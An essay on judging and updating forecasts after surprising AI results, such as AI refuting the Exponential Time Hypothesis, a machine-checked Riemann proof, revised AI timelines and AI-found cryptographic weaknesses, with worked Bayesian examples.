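On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which we have *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. There are 2^*n* settings. ETH says that for some fixed number *δ* above zero,

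steps needed in the worst case ≥ 2^(*δn*)

An algorithm refutes ETH if its running time eventually falls below this bound for every such *δ*, however small. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would refute it. As the number of variables rose from 100 to 400, its running time would grow about a thousandfold, compared with about a billionfold for 2^(0.1*n*). But 2^√*n* grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so refuting ETH doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

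According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm uses a modest amount of memory to count the exact number of solutions, not just decide whether one exists.

Three computer scientists gave their first reactions to the result in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was surprised but didn't expect the research built around it to disappear. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Russell Impagliazzo, who had also helped propose it, would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result, and he said he had no idea what research would be like in a year.

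The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He provided no readable version because his attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports differing reactions from mathematicians. Andrew Granville called the release garbled, and Maksym Radziwiłł said it didn't answer the question "why?", which he considers the point of mathematics. James Maynard thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in the field once people understood it.

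Both results immediately changed the status of earlier work, but in opposite directions. Many computer scientists had proved that certain problems take exponential time if ETH is true. Their theorems are still correct but no longer give any reason to think the problems are hard, though they may still be. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

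Number theorists had similarly proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or a broader version of it. Alpöge's method proved the broader version too, so those results no longer depend on an assumption. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* also notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

These effects required no training or reorganization, unlike the benefits of a new tool in a company. They are also permanent, because a disproof of ETH can't be undone. But they mostly change what researchers can conclude, and it may take years to learn how much they matter to anyone else.

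### New rules for papers and hiring

Some recent changes in academic life came before the famous AI results. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting before AI refuted ETH. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the rules to AI having made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The conference's two previous editions had drawn about 800 submissions each, and its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027.

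The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. According to STOC, the final list has 1,665 papers, more than twice the earlier number and above the expected range even with the limit. A fair comparison would require knowing how many papers people would have submitted without the limit. The committee calls the rules experiments, so it could drop them later.

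Hiring may change too. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The group wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Fortnow says counting papers was a problem before AI. He also expects researchers to word their accounts of AI use carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees start judging them by those accounts. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes a similar case for rewarding judgment over the number of results. It is too early to know how many departments will follow these proposals.

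### What is too early to judge

The complaint that nobody could read the Riemann proof weakened within days. Mowshowitz reported in his Thanksgiving update that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says some Fields medalists were beginning to understand it. It is still unclear whether the proof's ideas will help with other problems, and its length is not a reliable guide to that.

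Impagliazzo expected the ETH refutation to have immediate consequences for almost no one outside his field. But he noted that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough, and that these might eventually lead to better tools for analyzing data or make stronger encryption necessary. Calling the result useless now would be premature, as writing off the Atlantic telegraph was in 1860.

Commentators disagree most about what the results imply for AI itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, argued that people had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. His reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is that the methods should generalize to anything that can be tested, including making better AI. Naming the sign in advance matters because the famous problems AI had solved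 before could have been only the ones that happened to be easy for it.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes this possibility seriously but also describes another, that the ability might not extend beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector similarly expects AI to do best where logic alone decides the answer and worse where someone has to run an experiment. AlphaFold 2 fits this view less well because biology depends on experiments, but DeepMind could train it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured. Few experimental questions have so many known answers.

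In July 2026 Arvind Narayanan predicted that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) records. The autumn results are consistent with his prediction, but two weeks after the Riemann proof is much too soon to count them as evidence for it.

On prediction markets, the implied chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within a week. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the rise an overreaction. An AI proof of one famous conjecture is evidence that AI can prove others, but the problems may differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody knows how far today's methods are from settling P versus NP.

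### The tests commentators used

Commentators relied on five tests, and each of them was useful for a narrower purpose than people often assumed.

The right question about Watson was whether it could do more than it had demonstrated, because a quiz-playing computer has little value by itself. The same question would have been a poor reason to dismiss AlphaFold 2. Biologists had wanted to predict protein structures for fifty years, so the system could be important even if it never did anything else. It makes sense to consider first how valuable the demonstrated task is, and to worry about other tasks only if that value is low.

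When rivals reproduce an ability, that is good evidence it is real. In July 2021 a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Similarly, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. But the easier an ability is to reproduce, the less it may be worth to the company that had it first. Other companies could also make short AI videos, and that did not keep the Sora app from failing. A successful copy should therefore often make a forecaster more confident that the ability is real, and an investor less confident of its value to the company that had it first.

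Investors judged DeepSeek largely on cost, but they mistook the price of one training run for the price of developing a model. Cost also contributed to Sora's failure. Bill Peebles, who led the project, said a month after the launch that its economics were "completely unsustainable". High costs are a much worse sign for a service than for a discovery, because every new Sora video cost OpenAI money, whereas a company pays only once to find a proof, which everyone can then use for free.

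Low retention was one of the clearest warning signs for Sora. In the fall of 2025, Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, shared an outside estimate that only about 1 percent of users were still using the app after 30 days. Companies kept paying more for coding agents, which suggested that demand for them would last. Retention has no obvious equivalent for a theorem, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would remain true even if nobody returned to it. The closest substitute is whether other mathematicians start using the proof's ideas.

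Lean has made AI's mathematics much easier to check. Its kernel, a small program, tests each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the nonprofit that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Lean can't check whether the statement in the code is really the Riemann hypothesis, so a person still has to read the statement and its definitions. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Maynard making the same point, though he was already 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct.

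Checking the published proofs also can't show how often a system fails. A system that solves 372 of 400 problems fails far less often than one that solves 372 of 40,000, but the published proofs would look the same. An advisory panel that OpenAI created has asked AI companies to disclose how they choose the problems their models attempt, according to UA.News.

Watson's victory was also easy to check, since millions of people watched it. Its answers were harder to check later, when doctors used it for treatment recommendations. In 2018 the medical news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which specialists had found some of these recommendations unsafe and incorrect. AlphaFold 2 gives its users more help with checking, because it attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, which biologists can use to decide which parts to test in the laboratory.

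## How far to revise a forecast after a surprise

A forecaster who has confirmed that a new AI result is real still has to decide how much it should change their expectations. Bayes' rule answers this if they can supply two numbers, the odds they gave beforehand and a likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a new ability a 20 percent chance of lasting impact, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The ability then arrives suddenly. If lasting developments are twice as likely to arrive suddenly as those that fade, the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 0.5, which is a probability of about 33 percent. If both kinds are equally likely to arrive suddenly, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays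 at 20 percent.

### The missing count

The likelihood ratio depends on how often unimportant developments arrive suddenly, which hardly anyone has counted. The table shows three made-up histories, each with 20 developments that lasted and 80 that faded.

| Lasting developments that arrived suddenly | Fading developments that arrived suddenly | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a sudden arrival lasts |
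|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 0.67 | 14% |

Like any list of famous breakthroughs, the ten historical jumps described earlier fill in only the first column, because nobody knows how many similar jumps were forgotten. The studies of unusual research papers did count failures, and their ratios of 1.4 and 9 would raise a 20 percent chance to 26 or 69 percent. However, those studies measured novelty and citations rather than suddenness and use.

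Until someone makes the count, a forecaster can try a range of ratios. Ratios from ½ to 2 turn a prior of 20 percent into anything from 11 to 33 percent. If an investor would make the same decision at both ends of that range, the investor doesn't need the exact ratio.

The size of a surprise is a poor guide to the size of the revision. Suppose a forecaster gave an ability a 2 percent chance of arriving this year, whether or not it would have lasting impact. Its arrival is a surprise of 5.6 bits, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the forecaster's estimate of the chance of lasting impact shouldn't change.

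Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a forecast from 20 percent to 50 percent. If the second is a news story about the first, the forecast should rise only to 33 percent.

### One surprise, several forecasts

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line in April 2026, which bore most directly on forecasts of Anthropic's next record. A forecaster who thought the whole gap was real and would persist should have raised that forecast by 5.8 points, while one who attributed half the gap to measurement error should have raised it by about 3.

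A single score provides much less evidence about the rate of progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that the rate has doubled from 13.6 points a year to 27.2, and that scores typically miss the true trend line by about 3 points. After two months, the two possible trend lines are 2.3 points apart. If errors are normally distributed, a score exactly on the faster line is about 1.3 times as likely if the rate has doubled as if it hasn't, which raises the probability of doubling from 20 percent to 25. After six months, the lines are 6.8 points apart, and a score on the faster line is about 13 times as likely if the rate has doubled, which raises the original 20 percent to 77.

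A sudden jump in capability may barely change the date of wide use. Suppose AI needs two more years of progress to read medical scans reliably, after which hospitals need six years to test it, get it approved and reorganize their work. A jump worth five months of progress would shorten the wait for wide use from eight years to about seven years and seven months. Even doubling the rate of progress would shorten it to seven years.

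The size of AI's effect on society should usually move least, because it depends on all of these things and on how people respond.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published its revisions often enough for others to check them. The table lists four of these revisions.

| Date | Milestone | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Three to five years later than in the group's earlier model |
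| April 2026 | Automated coder | From late 2029 to mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | From even odds before 2029, in the most aggressive forecast, to probably 2027 in all of them |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, is AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

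Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the first revision by saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. His own estimate was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and the new model put superintelligence in 2034. Some coverage made the change look larger than it was by comparing these dates with 2027, since Kokotajlo's forecasts were already later than that when the scenario came out.

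Much of the change also came from the model rather than from events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Less than a year later, METR's evidence of such a speedup counted against that assumption and became the main reason for the project's largest revision in the other direction.

Other people lengthened their forecasts that winter for different reasons. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said many had noticed how uneven AI's performance was and how much inertia the real world had (quoted in HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). Uneven performance is a reason to expect capable AI later, but inertia is only a reason to expect later social effects, since it has little to do with when an AI company automates its own programming.

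By August the project had stopped relying only on METR's time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second method, they estimate how long the excess speedup (the speedup minus one) takes to double. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the excess doubles every six months, AI will make them twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year. The new methods barely changed the forecast, but the group felt somewhat more confident in it.

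Lifland and colleagues then took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent, so the surprise was more than 4.6 bits.

The forecasters revised their forecast partly by simulating many possible histories and keeping only those in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. The median arrival date for the superhuman researcher in these histories was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the date later, because it implied that AI's contribution had been growing less steeply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

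Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule, but it works badly when the evidence is uncertain or the model is wrong. If fewer than 40 of 1,000 simulated histories match the evidence, those that do will mostly be unusual ones in which everything went fast. The real cause of the surprise may be something the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no firm conclusion.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters just as much. Suppose a forecaster had given the large speedup a 4 percent chance, and that an investigation like METR's would report such a speedup 80 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After the report, the forecaster would raise that chance to 25 percent. A forecaster who started at 20 percent would raise it to 67 percent. Filtering on a speedup of 1.7 treats the report as certainly right. The simpler extrapolations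 are only a partial check, since several of them also rely on data from Anthropic.

### Sentinel and the LEAP panel

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article about AI speeding up research, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That cuts the remaining wait by roughly half or more. A single date doesn't show how confident a group is, though. Two forecasters could both give 2028 even if one thinks it only slightly more likely than 2032 and the other has almost ruled out 2032.

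The panelists in LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts and superforecasters, had changed their forecasts much less by the spring. They rated AI's impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026.

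| Group | Mean level in 2025 | Mean level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is larger than it sounds. It is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from credit cards to electricity. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent.

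Of the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered both times, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. The other 74 percent changed theirs by one level or less.

During the second survey, a new model nearly reached the time horizon that the experts expected by the end of the year. This alone didn't require them to raise their impact ratings sharply, because a forecaster can expect AI to be as important as electricity and still be wrong about how soon it will complete three-hour tasks. The survey ended before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report, so it can't show how the panel responded to them.

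### Signs of over- and under-reaction

A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives an event a 30 percent chance but thinks tomorrow's report is equally likely to raise that to 50 percent or leave it at 30, they should already be at 40. A run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster has been reacting too slowly.

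The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts three times in 2026, which fits a pattern of under-reaction. But three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and the revision before them lengthened the forecasts. Stronger evidence of under-reaction comes from Todd, who found that most forecasts of AI's abilities over the previous 18 months had been too low.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting to METR's report by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought many of the revisions were months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. His earlier post on the report noted that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz made only minor changes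 to his own forecast.

Mowshowitz's dispute with the AI Futures Project is narrower than it sounds. He put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, while they put it somewhere above. Both consider the outcome too uncertain for anyone to rely on a single date, and Mowshowitz recommends plans that would work whether or not one arrives in 2027.

Skeptics had a better reason to resist a large revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one who said the report "is missing too much", because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. Others questioned how well METR could check a company whose cooperation it needs. These are reasons to use a smaller likelihood ratio, but not to ignore the report. The November revisions were probably in the right direction, but their size is harder to defend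 on METR's report alone, especially for forecasters who had considered such a speedup very unlikely.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows why it helps to find the assumption that failed. She estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers would have it, which gave a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her premises were right, including rapid growth in spending on AI. Her main mistake was assuming that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when efficiency roughly tripled each year. She said at the time that she had researched this part least.

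The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement in methods. Suppose AI needs a millionfold increase in effective computation, and real computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. The increase takes about nine years if methods improve at the rate Cotra assumed, and about six at the actual rate. A forecaster who only moved the final date earlier after each surprise would have kept the wrong rate and continued to be surprised.

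### A written review

Memory is unreliable after a surprise, because people tend to recall having expected what happened. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping a short record:

1. Write down the claim, including the measure and the period, and the probability you gave it before the news. If you had none, estimate one from comparable cases.
2. Say what was sudden about the event. It may have been a discontinuity, a surprise, an unveiling, fast uptake, or more than one of these.
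3. List what you would expect to see after one month, six months and two years if the impact will last. For each sign, estimate how likely it is if the impact lasts and if it fades.
4. Set dates for the three reviews, and revise the forecast on each date even if nothing seems to have happened.

With the two estimates from the third step, a forecaster can also update when the sign doesn't appear. Suppose a forecaster expects 80 percent of lasting products to be adding paying users after six months, compared with 40 percent of those that will fade. If the sign appears, the ratio is 2, and a 20 percent chance of lasting rises to 33 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the chance falls to about 8 percent. Without a review date, people are more likely to notice when the sign appears than when it doesn't.

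A month after a surprise, a forecaster can check whether outsiders have reproduced the ability. It takes longer to measure whether people keep using it and paying for it, and changes in how work is organized may not be visible for two years.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

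The statement followed several days of confusion. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change their algorithms quickly.

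Reports on December 6 made the finding itself look more solid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios' view that the companies were trying to calm fears about encryption.

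This was an unveiling for the public, since the companies had made the discoveries in recent months and the flaws were much older. It was probably also a surprise, though few people had recorded a probability for it. Outsiders can't tell whether it was a discontinuity without knowing which algorithms are affected and by how much.

A forecaster should separate the claim that someone will use the weaknesses in a successful attack from the claim that organizations will move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, sooner than they otherwise would have. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new US standards don't share the weaknesses, and they have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Eight technology companies backed the government's call for a faster transition.

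Much of the migration would have happened anyway. Earlier in the year, an executive order had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. New US national security purchases were also already required to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Meeting the purchasing requirement would therefore be almost no evidence that the December news had an effect. The table separates signs of a faster migration from developments that were already likely.

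| Review | Sign that the news sped up migration | Likely without the news |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | More large organizations announce earlier dates | New national security purchases follow the January rule |
| July 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI have finished, and others are reissuing certificates with new algorithms | Browsers and cloud providers offer more post-quantum connections |
| December 2028 | Organizations have replaced hardware they couldn't update, well ahead of earlier plans | Large British organizations have migration plans |

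The second review is in July so that the companies' own deadline will have passed. British guidance already asked large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. A British decision to bring those dates forward, citing the discoveries, would be much stronger evidence than a plan that arrived on time.

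Some of the NSA's advice is quick to follow. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that operators can reduce many servers' exposure by changing settings and moving to TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol that secures web connections. Replacing hardware is slower and more expensive. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some components that check a device's software may be impossible to update after purchase. An organization that has paid to replace them is unlikely to return to the old ones, even if the December discoveries turn out to be hard to exploit.

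The new standards could also need replacing. On November 30 Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind two of them, though cryptographers said it fell far short of breaking either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A reviewer in 2028 should therefore check both which algorithm organizations use and whether they can replace it quickly.

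Bitcoin's price is a much less useful sign. Bitcoin signatures rely on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the joint statement didn't say whether this was affected. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement, then lost the gain within hours.

People can act before they have settled on a forecast. In early December Mowshowitz put off a full assessment until the situation was clearer but told readers to upgrade their cryptography anyway. This makes sense for an organization that will have to upgrade by 2030 in any case, because acting now mainly changes when it pays. But an investor who sells because of the news may later find that the sale was a mistake.

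If no attack is known by the end of 2028, that would be weak evidence that the weaknesses were unimportant. Organizations might have replaced the vulnerable systems in time, or an attacker might have kept a success secret. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Upgrades cannot protect data that has already been collected.
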